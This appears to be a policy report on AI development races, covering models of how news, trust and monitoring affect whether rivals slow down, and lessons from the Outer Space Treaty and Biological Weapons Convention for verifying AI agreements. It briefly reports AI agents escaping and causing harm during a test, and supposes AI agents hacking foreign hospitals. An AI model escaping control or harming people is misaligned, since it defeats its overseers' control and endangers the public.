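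Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if detection is fast enough, the firms overshoot the stopping point on average by at most a constant times 1/ω, so halving the detection delay roughly halves the limit. The proof requires that the harm from a rival's progress never fades away. In the example, that harm shrinks towards zero, so the guarantee does not apply, although faster news still reduces the temptation to wait.

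Slow news about a rival is a less serious obstacle to slowing a race than distrust. If news is slow enough, racing forever can become an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but the delay may have to be very long. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a race would on average lead to disaster within a year, yet the firms could get stuck in it only if the average delay exceeded 15 years.

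### Why faster news can make restraint harder

To study distrust, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a fanatic that never stops, whatever its rival does. Trust is the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational instead. They use a very dangerous technology that both firms would stop developing at once if each were sure of the other. If we take their numbers and an average delay of two years, there are three zones:

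- **Trust below about 9%:** no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- **Trust between about 9% and 17%:** rational firms may all stop at once or may race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **Trust above about 17%:** a firm may be willing to stop first. The chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows. At 50% trust, it is at most 4%.

Such low levels of trust are sufficient only because the technology is so dangerous that racing is worth little.

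Faster detection does not always help. Suppose the two firms have agreed to stop on a certain date, and each puts the chance that the other is rational at about 8%. A firm could stop on the date, or it could carry on until it sees that its rival has stopped. If there is no agreed date that both will keep, it could stop first in the hope that a rational rival will follow, or never stop at all. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these values, again in years of current profit:

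| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Carry on until the rival's stop is visible | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.1 years | 1.51 | 1.63 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 3.3 years, waiting for proof means years of extra danger, so keeping the agreement is better. With a delay of 1.1 years, waiting adds little enough danger to be tempting. Both firms then wait for proof that neither provides, and because going first is still worse than racing, neither stops. With a delay of six months, a firm that goes first can expect a rational rival to follow soon, so going first is slightly better than racing forever.

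At this level of trust, the agreed stop fails once the average delay drops below about 2.3 years, and stopping becomes worthwhile again only below about seven months. Even then, the improvement is modest at first. With a six-month delay, Fudenberg and Koh's result shows only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most about 90%.

This perverse effect deserves less weight than the general benefit of fast news, because with these numbers it appears only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. But it suggests that two governments with very little trust should not rely on an agreed stopping date and moderately good monitoring. They would do better to arrange for one side to stop first, in small steps that the other can confirm within weeks.

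Two other assumptions in Fudenberg and Koh's model matter for policy. The first is that firms cannot restart after stopping, although real developers can. The threat to resume could sustain either an earlier stop or a longer race. The second is that the danger ends when development stops, although existing AI models might remain dangerous. If they do, a firm cannot escape the existing risk by stopping, so only the increase in risk from further progress should deter it. The firms in the worked example would then never stop, because their hazard is constant.

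### Progress that a rival cannot see

A developer may also slow down without stopping, and then its rival needs to know its speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady fraction g of the maximum speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. If both firms develop at the same speed as safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they never run this risk.

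Whether the firms pace themselves depends on the hazard of letting development get ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it develops at full speed, and β the rate at which a rival's full-speed progress reduces that profit. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last, because racing is more profitable even when both firms do it. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and endless racing is not. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

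Unreleased models make pacing harder. If a firm's progress becomes visible only after a lag L, when it deploys the model, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed. If g is one half and the lag is one year, the lead equals six months of full-speed development.

The longest delay in detecting cheating at which firms will still pace depends heavily on the hazard. In the following invented example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, g is 0.5 and firms discount the future by 30% a year. Each firm paces until it finds out that the other has cheated, then races forever.

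| Hazard per year when AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | None |
| 0.13 | 12 weeks |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

Transparency about internal capabilities is most useful when the danger is real but moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside companies to report on unreleased models, since this shortens the delay before others learn what those models can do. Rival states would need an evaluator they both accept, which is harder to arrange.

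The September model probably understates the need for such reports because it allows for disasters only from deployed AI models, whereas OpenAI's escaped agents did harm during a test. If unreleased models are also dangerous, a rival has reason to want to know about them even when nobody is cheating.

### Warnings that reveal progress

A rival can also learn from a report of danger that the developer has made progress. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find serious flaws in widely used software, competitors learned that such a model existed. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, concedes that public records do not show whether this changed OpenAI's plans. In mathematics, though, OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

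In Ding's model, a laboratory finds solid evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publishing it helps defenders prevent an accident. It also makes the rival more cautious about the danger but more worried about being behind. The rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

In a numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival is willing to speed up if it thinks the sender is at least 60% likely to be advanced. 18% of the advanced laboratories publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If it always did, so few advanced laboratories would publish warnings that speeding up in response would no longer be worthwhile.

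Rewarding laboratories for warnings can therefore backfire. When Ding raises a laboratory's return from publishing from 4 to 7, warnings become more common, but the rival now speeds up after every one. The warnings then raise the chance of an accident by 0.08 percentage points, whereas before they reduced it by 0.02 points. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because a laboratory that wants only to prevent accidents would not publish if it expected harm from the rival's reaction to outweigh the warning's benefit.

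The results are much better when laboratories can warn defenders through a confidential channel as well as publicly. The rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows to 0.16 points. Of the advanced laboratories that report, most still do so publicly, but about a third use the confidential channel.

States that warn each other can only partly use this solution, because the rival government is one of the defenders that need the warning. The sender could leave out how its model performed and which methods produced it, but the rival could still infer the sender's progress from the danger itself.

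Ding also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If it cannot, news of progress might discourage it from trying. As with news about relative position, the effect of such news depends on how close the race is.

### A race in the laboratory

People may not behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on an online game in which each of 338 participants played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

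In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, which the players shared if they tied. A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all earnings from the game. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

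Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players whose maximum risk was 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those whose maximum was 60%. Players' scores on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, and the clearest was that players tended to imitate their opponents. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

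The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead reduced a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead slightly increased the estimated chance of choosing Unsafe again.

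All the players could see their opponent's last choice, position and accumulated risk, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have behaved better with less information. It does suggest that people who see a rival cutting corners are more likely to do the same. Seeing a rival show restraint may likewise encourage restraint. An experiment that hid the opponent's choices from some players, or revealed them late, would test the models much more directly.

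### From two firms to two states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. The argument about stopping applies if both governments fear a disaster that would cost them nearly everything, and if each can stop its developers. It is less convincing for a government that regards losing the race as just as bad as such a disaster.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. If ψ is 1 and a state pauses while its rival's capability rises from 10 to 12, its security falls by 2. A state that cares only about this difference will always race, and learning that its rival has stopped just gives it a chance to get ahead. The formula leaves out the possibility of disaster, whereas the firms in the worked example stop because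 advancing further puts everything they have at risk. How much transparency can help depends on which description is closer to how governments think.

Governments also have to agree on how large the danger is. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms know the hazard. Suppose instead that one firm in the worked example estimates it at 0.1 and the other at 0.02. The first would want to stop at t = 4 and the second only at t = 24, and seeing its rival stop would not change the second firm's mind. Shared evidence about the danger could narrow this difference, a good argument for joint safety tests even if they reveal some progress.

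News about a rival can also provoke a state to attack, which firms can rarely do. In one of Patell and Guest's models, a state nearing a decisive advantage tries to convince its rival that it will not abuse that advantage, but the rival can attack first. If a report put the leading state six months from its goal, the rival would know how long it had left to act. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Bas and Coe's earlier finding that an arms programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does.

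Two-player models simplify a great deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists some of its own model's omissions: additional countries, repeated moves, policies between a complete halt and an unrestricted race, and a ruling party's wish to stay in power. Fudenberg and Koh argue that the result about stopping extends to any number of firms if all can see each other, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will follow. With delays and distrust, a large group would presumably find stopping much harder, since a single firm that continues is enough to keep everyone in danger.

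Information also costs money, and in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), as in the earlier data centre example, neither government will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperation.

### Choosing what to disclose

These models best support sharing news that a developer has stopped or slowed, provided that the news is true and arrives quickly. A rival that learns of a stop can stop too, but one that learns it is slightly behind can only hurry or give up. Rivals would have little reason to believe an announced pause they could not confirm, so states that want this benefit should give priority to checks that detect a restart within weeks.

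Internal capabilities are a harder case because the same report can reveal both compliance and relative position. If two states have agreed on a pace, each needs to know that the other's unreleased models are within the limit, but not that they are 3% better than its own. A report limited to whether a model is above or below an agreed level would give most of the reassurance with less provocation. The neutral data centre that Harack proposed could produce such a report.

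It is riskier to publish exact scores, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's perplexity figures, or to announce milestones when no agreement exists. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, publishing the scores is safe if one company is far ahead or if luck decides the race. If the companies are close and a small lead usually wins, they should agree on limits before they compare scores.

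## What the Outer Space Treaty shows

Rival states have sometimes agreed on limits they could barely check. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the United States and the Soviet Union both joined it during the Cold War. It now has 118 parties, according to Secure World Foundation (2026), a space-policy organisation. As far as anyone knows, no country has broken the ban.

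Verity Harding, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, suggested that AI governance could learn from the Outer Space Treaty. *Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020) argued that governments reached agreement at a time at least as dangerous as the present, and that keeping the text short and limited helped. A basic legal framework was in place by the time people landed on the Moon. The history supports Harding's argument about cooperation, but the treaty is a poor model for verifying AI agreements because it has almost no provisions for verification.

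### What the treaty requires

These are the articles that matter most for AI, from the text published by the United Nations (2002):

| Article | What states must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Keep nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and off the Moon | Other weapons in orbit are legal |
| VI | Answer for all their national space activity, and authorise and supervise private operators | Each state decides how to supervise |
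| VII | Pay for damage that their space objects cause to other states | The victim must know whose object it was |
| IX | Consult others before an activity that could interfere harmfully with their peaceful use of space | The state planning the activity judges the risk |
| X | Consider requests from other states to observe the flight of their space objects | A state may refuse |
| XI | Inform the UN, scientists and the public about their space activities | Only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable" |
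| XII | Open their stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to each other's representatives | Does not apply in orbit |

Only Article XII lets one state's representatives enter another's facilities, and it applies only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, where nobody has yet built a station. The treaty has no equivalent rule for orbit, where a nuclear weapon would threaten people on Earth. An AI treaty on the same pattern would let inspectors into data centres not yet built, but not into those already in use.

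Article XI looks more useful for AI because it covers the nature, conduct, locations and results of a state's activities. But each state decides how much of this information is practicable to release. A government that wanted to hide a training run could say that security made disclosure impracticable, and its rivals would have little basis in the treaty's wording to object.

The ban in Article IV is narrow. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States had weapons in orbit. Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) points out that the treaty allows weapons in orbit as long as they are not weapons of mass destruction. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, has noted that experts disagree about whether the ban covers a nuclear missile that enters orbit but comes down before completing a full circle.

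### Why the rivals did without inspections

The lack of inspections was deliberate. In 1960 President Eisenhower wanted the United Nations to verify any ban. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) uses declassified files to explain why the United States dropped this demand. A secret committee of officials unanimously advised President Kennedy against a ban. They feared that inspectors would expose America's new spy satellites, and they had no way to find a small warhead once it was in orbit.

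Kennedy rejected the advice. In July 1962 he questioned whether the United States had to insist on inspection for every subject, and asked whether its own intelligence systems could detect nuclear weapons in space. The Soviet Union was just as wary of inspectors. In September 1963 an American official privately told a Soviet diplomat that Washington would not insist on them. Moscow soon publicly proposed a ban on such weapons, and the UN General Assembly adopted one in October. The treaty later reused its wording.

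Both governments faced a trade-off between transparency and security because they thought inspection would reveal too much. Unusually, they made the agreement anyway. States have used national technical means to check compliance ever since.

They could do this partly because they were giving up little. Both already had missiles on the ground that could hit each other's cities. A warhead in low orbit passes over a particular target only occasionally, and its owner cannot easily repair it. Exploding one in space also does indiscriminate damage. In July 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime damaged at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or went up in the following weeks.

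States could also see each other's launches from afar, but not what the rockets carried, so they were more likely to notice a large deployment than a single hidden warhead. That seems to have been enough for the US government. According to Porteous, one of Kennedy's advisers thought there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how much a state gains by cheating. In the invented data centre example, a secret training run gained the state 30 if nobody noticed and lost it 20 if inspectors caught it, so only a detection chance above 60% would deter it. If the forbidden act were worth only 2, a chance of about 9% would be enough, and satellites alone, which gave 10% in that example, could support the agreement. Nuclear weapons in orbit were probably close to this low-value case in 1967, but frontier AI is not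 if governments believe that a lead could be decisive.

### Registration and the Cosmos 954 claim

The Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975, is one of two later agreements that filled in some of the treaty's details. It requires states to report each launched object to a public UN register. An entry gives the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's general function. States report as soon as practicable, which is usually after the launch.

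The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) estimates on its page *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* that states have registered about 85% of all satellites and other spacecraft. States registered a record 2,636 satellites in 2025, according to a UNOOSA post that Gondola reproduced.

Coverage of 85% is fairly good for a register that helps to identify which state is responsible for an object. The same coverage would be poor for verification, because a state that cheats chooses what to leave out. A state that declared 85% of a million AI chips would still have 150,000 undeclared, more than the whole data centre in the earlier example. A chip register would also be hard to keep current, because owners can resell chips or rent them out by the hour. UNOOSA accepts that even satellite registration has to catch up with large constellations and transfers of ownership.

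The other agreement, the Liability Convention of 1972, makes a launching state pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if the state was not careless. Canada relied on the convention after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canadian territory on 24 January 1978. Debris fell on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, and some of it was radioactive enough to kill.

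The Soviet Union had told the UN about the satellite two months after launching it, but did not warn Canada that it was about to fall. In its statement of claim, reprinted in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada complained about the lack of warning and the slow replies to urgent questions. Canadian officials asked about the satellite on the day of the crash, but the most useful answers did not arrive until May.

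The search and clean-up cost nearly C$14 million. *After the Fall*, a study in the McGill Law Journal, explains that Canada claimed only C$6.04 million, leaving out staff and equipment costs it would have incurred anyway. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about a fifth of the total cost, without expressly acknowledging liability.

This was a modest success for accountability, since a superpower paid a much weaker state in the opposing alliance. But the sum was too small to deter anyone, and the facts were unusually easy to prove. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet officials admitted the debris was theirs. A government whose hospitals had been hacked by AI agents could not count on either kind of evidence. The late answers are also a warning for any AI incident system, because Canada needed the information in the first hours, before its crews handled the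 debris.

### Consultations that never happened

States have made even less use of Article IX. It goes back to Project West Ford in the early 1960s, when the US Air Force released tens of pounds of fine copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers feared for their observations, the Soviet Union complained at the UN, and the US government promised to consult others before any similar experiment. The treaty turned this promise into a general duty to consult and gave states the right to request consultation about another state's plans.

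Listner, in *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities*, found in 2022 that no state had ever formally used either provision, although there had been many occasions to do so. The United States destroyed satellites with missiles in 1985 and 2008, as did China in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. The Chinese test took place at an altitude of 865 kilometres, according to Project Ploughshares (2025), and about 2,850 trackable pieces of debris were still in orbit 15 years later.

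China said it had alerted the United States and Japan before its test, but it did not invoke Article IX. Japan asked for confirmation only afterwards. Listner thinks Western intelligence agencies probably knew the test was coming, yet their governments did not ask for consultation. Asking could have exposed their sources and set a precedent that rivals might use to pry into American military projects.

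A duty to consult before a risky training run would probably go unused too. The developer's government would not want to explain the run, and a rival that had learned of it from spies would not want to reveal how. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, describes a similar reluctance among governments that can demand inspections of another state but have not done so when a great power backed the suspect. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger a check automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. For instance, two states could agree that any unannounced jump in a data centre's power use above a set level starts a consultation within 48 hours.

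Pledges about visible acts may work better. The United States promised in April 2022 not to carry out further destructive tests with missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. That December, China and Russia voted against a UN resolution asking all states to make the same promise. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, reports the view that such pledges have helped to prevent tests since 2021, and that a ban could be verified because everyone can see a test. But the lack of tests since 2021 is weak evidence that the pledges work, because these tests were always rare, and the first two were 22 years apart.

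### A suspected weapon that nobody can inspect

In 2024 the American government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to place in orbit and use against satellites. President Vladimir Putin denied it. That April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban in Article IV. Russia vetoed the resolution and China abstained.

The accusation became more specific in November 2026. On 20 November, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) described a new US Defense Intelligence Agency report that repeated it. Days later, German media reported that a satellite called Sputnik-S had been fitted with a nuclear warhead several years earlier and was in storage near Moscow. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026), the German media also reported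 that Western intelligence services agreed the satellite might go into orbit before the end of the year.

Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports groundless and said Russia strictly obeyed the treaty. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, also doubted there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit (Cole, 2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*).

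Other governments have no agreed way to find out who is right, because neither the treaty nor any other international agreement sets out a procedure for checking what a satellite carries (Cotterell 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*). The Security Council cannot provide one, since Russia can veto its decisions. States are left to rely on national technical means, which do not settle a dispute once the parties stop believing each other.

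Even if the reports are correct, Russia has not yet broken Article IV, which forbids placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but does not mention building one. An AI agreement that covered only the release of dangerous models would have the same gap. The effects would be worse because a company or an army can use an unreleased model as soon as it works, while a warhead in storage cannot destroy a satellite.

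Russia also has more reason to want the weapon than the Soviet Union had in 1967. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) explains that Moscow has long included destroying American satellites in its plans for nuclear war. Missiles that hit one satellite at a time are of little use against a network like SpaceX's Starlink, which had 7,852 satellites in steady operation in March 2026. A single nuclear explosion would immediately affect about a fifth of low Earth orbit, and the remaining radiation could damage more satellites for months or years. These figures come from *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026). General Stephen Whiting, who leads US Space Command, testified that such a weapon would endanger every country's satellites, including Russia's own (quoted in Defense One, 2026). This danger is still a reason for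 restraint, but a weaker one for a state that depends on satellites less than its enemy does.

The ban therefore needs much stronger checks now than it did in 1967, but nobody has added any, even though the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, wrote in 1963 that unforeseen events might make further assurance desirable. This counts against signing a simple AI agreement first and hoping to add verification later. Europe's military notices did develop into inspections within 15 years, but the space treaty has gone 59 years without a similar change.

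Inspection may now be technically possible. Huber proposes satellites that would fly close to a suspect satellite, direct a weak beam of radiation at it and look for the neutrons that a warhead would give off. Checking all 7,852 Starlink satellites within five years, with a 90% chance of finding a single warhead, would take 69 inspector satellites of the slowest type. Checking a random tenth would take 17. If a state had hidden five warheads, each would have a 10% chance of being in the sample and, if sampled, a 90% chance of being found, so inspectors would find at least one about 37% of the time. The equipment needs a laser that nobody has yet adapted for use in space, and the satellites' owner would have to agree to the close approaches.

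Experts who met in Geneva in May 2026 reached a similar view. Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) recommends combining verification methods, such as launch-site inspections, radiation sensors and commercial tracking data, without reopening the treaty. It also recommends making satellites harder to destroy, so that the banned weapon is less useful. The AI equivalent would be better defences against cyberattacks, which would make a secret lead in hacking less tempting.

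### How AI research differs

| | Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | AI research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | Small, because missiles on the ground did a similar job | Possibly decisive |
| What a rival can see | Launches, though not the cargo | Data centres and their power supply, though not the work or the unreleased models |
| Line between allowed and banned | Clear. A warhead is on board or it is not | Blurred. The same chips and models serve both purposes |
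| Who does the work | Mainly two governments | Mainly companies |
| Who suffers from a disaster | Everyone with satellites, including the attacker | Possibly everyone, if people lose control of an AI system |
| State of the technology | Nobody had deployed the weapon | Businesses and armies already use it |

Only the row on disasters clearly favours an AI agreement. Even there, the space negotiators had an advantage because Starfish Prime had shown both governments what a nuclear explosion does to satellites. Governments have no comparable shared evidence of an AI catastrophe, and many officials doubt that one is likely.

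Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation raised two objections to Harding's analogy in Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty*. The first is that algorithms are already everywhere, whereas few people had any stake in spaceflight in the 1960s. The second is that any fixed set of rules will go out of date, so governments need a body that can revise them. The record since 1967 strongly supports the second objection, because the treaty created no such body and its parties have never closed the gap in Article IV.

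Writers mainly interested in verification tend to choose other precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties the strongest, because they combine binding duties with technical inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) prefers nuclear arms control, where inspectors also had to protect secrets, cover companies as well as governments, and account for dual-use items across a whole country. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes from several cases that AI agreements will need robust verification. These writers are right to look elsewhere for inspection methods. The space treaty is more useful on the problem of private companies.

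### Making states answer for their companies

Under Article VI, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Companies' activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow commercial activity.

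Harding writes that the treaty does not account for companies such as SpaceX. It does leave many commercial questions unaddressed, such as the sale of assets in space, but Article VI covers private operators. Secure World Foundation's *Letter to U.S. Senate on the Outer Space Treaty* (2017) gives the treaty's provision for private activity as a reason for the United States to stay in it.

An AI version of Article VI would make each state responsible for frontier AI developed by its companies, and require it to license and supervise those companies. Suppose a company's AI agents hack into hospitals in another country. General international law holds a state responsible for private conduct only in limited circumstances, so the hospitals' government might have to show that the company's state directed the company or failed to take reasonable care. Under a rule like Article VI, it would only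 need to show that the agents belonged to that state's company and did something the agreement forbade.

This idea applies to AI better than the rest of the treaty does because it does not depend on states gaining nothing from cheating or on cheating being visible from afar. A minister could no longer excuse a dangerous model by truthfully saying that he did not know about it, so the government would have a reason to find out what its companies' unreleased models can do.

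Some parts would need adapting for AI. A rocket needs a launch site, which gives the state an obvious place to apply its rules. The nearest equivalent in AI is the large data centre, so the duty would work best for the biggest training runs. A company might also be based in one country and train its models in another. Under Article VII, the state that launches an object, the state that pays for the launch and the state whose territory or facility is used are all liable for the object. An AI agreement could similarly hold both the developer's home state and the data centre's host state responsible.

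Models that anyone can download are harder to supervise. Under Article VIII, a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, wherever it goes. A developer's government has no such control over a model once people abroad have copied it, so it has to supervise the model before release.

Supervision can also be weak in practice. Huber recounts that during the war in Ukraine, Starlink's operator decided on its own how far Ukrainian forces could use the network for attacks, and that the Pentagon later bought the service under contract. Russia has told the UN that such "quasi-civilian infrastructure" may become a legitimate target.

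Russia's reaction points to a drawback of Article VI. If a government has to approve every large training run, its rivals may treat each one as a government project. Chinese military researchers already saw AlphaGo that way, even though it had no government licence. Publishing the licence conditions would help a little, because rivals could then see whether the government was asking companies for safety tests or for weapons.

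## What oversight of biological research shows

Governments have supervised risky biological research for decades, so there is evidence on whether such supervision reassures other countries. Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), states promise each other never to make biological weapons. Separately, each country has its own rules for scientists whose work could cause harm if a germ escaped or somebody misused the results. Governments wrote these rules mainly to prevent accidents and misuse, and any effect on foreign opinion is a by-product.

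### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. It has 189 member states, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit is the convention's secretariat, and in 2022 the members decided to enlarge it from three people to four. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

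Whether something breaks the Biological Weapons Convention's ban depends on its purpose. A state may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, for example, but not to fill a bomb. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, explains this "general purpose criterion" in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The criterion keeps the ban up to date because it also covers germs nobody has discovered yet.

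It also makes cheating hard to prove. An inspector who finds anthrax bacteria still has to work out why they are there, and dual-use equipment such as fermenters may not provide the answer. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that early efforts at control considered restrictions on breweries. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible.

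### The annual declarations

In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they extended the list of subjects. These declarations are called confidence-building measures, and nobody checks them. The table shows what the forms have covered since their last revision in 2011, with a rough AI equivalent for each subject.

| Subject | What a state reports | AI equivalent |
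|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Sites that handle the most dangerous germs, with their location, funding and type of work | Frontier AI developers |
| Biodefence | Research programmes on defence against biological weapons | Military AI research |
| Outbreaks | Unusual outbreaks of disease | AI incidents |
| Publication | Policy on publishing research | Policy on releasing models and methods |
| Laws | Legislation and export rules | Licensing and export rules |
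| Past programmes | Offensive and defensive work since 1946 | Earlier military AI projects |
| Vaccine plants | Factories that make vaccines for people | Commercial data centres |

CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 confidence-building reports filed under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) for 2023 and 113 for 2024. Both were records, but 113 is only about 60% of the members, nearly four decades after the system began. The UN makes a report public only if the state that filed it consents, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*. Usually only a minority of states do, and only member governments can read the other reports.

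Guthrie reports broad agreement that the declarations contain too little detail to judge whether a state is complying. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, add that the declarations' completeness and accuracy are in doubt, and that few people analyse them. Longer forms might provide more detail, but fewer states might then fill them in.

States also tend to propose questions that would mainly burden other states. Russia wants the forms to cover military biological work that a state does on another country's territory, a change aimed largely at the United States. Lewis remembers China proposing limits in conventional arms talks that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. In negotiations on AI declarations, the United States might similarly propose questions about links between companies and the army, and China might propose questions about the number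 of advanced chips.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked there and in military laboratories, and some of them turned smallpox, plague and anthrax into weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and repeated that explanation when the United States asked about the outbreak under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the same explanation to American audiences, and some scientists found it plausible. Independent researchers could not investigate in the city until 1992, when they found that most of the victims had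 lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

When the annual declarations began in 1987, the Soviet Union filed them but omitted its biological weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* attributes the programme's exposure to defectors. The first was Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Leningrad institute, who fled to Britain in 1989.

Pasechnik exposed what the declarations had hidden, but only about 15 years after Biopreparat began, so his case is mixed evidence for relying on whistleblowers to reveal secret AI projects. An AI engineer would probably talk sooner, but even a two-year delay could be too long if a small lead is decisive.

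Visits came next, starting in January 1991, when American and British officials toured four Biopreparat sites and their hosts denied making weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, was among the Soviet officials who toured American sites that December. He later recalled finding no sign of an American weapons programme and being pressured to report that one existed. The visit convinced him but did not change the official Soviet position, and he left for the United States in 1992.

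President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and that September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's laboratories. They completed some visits to civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but could not agree on rules for military ones, and the process gradually ended. The end of the Cold War and Yeltsin's admission had made conditions unusually favourable, but the Russian military did not want to open its laboratories, and the Western governments were wary of the access Russia demanded in return. American officials still accuse Russia of having a biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

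### The protocol that failed in 2001

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to randomly chosen sites, investigations on request and an organisation to run them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks stopped. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories at risk.

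The transparency-security trade-off makes it hard to answer both objections at once. The negotiators had tried to protect companies by limiting what visitors could see, which gave critics reason to say that the visits would find nothing.

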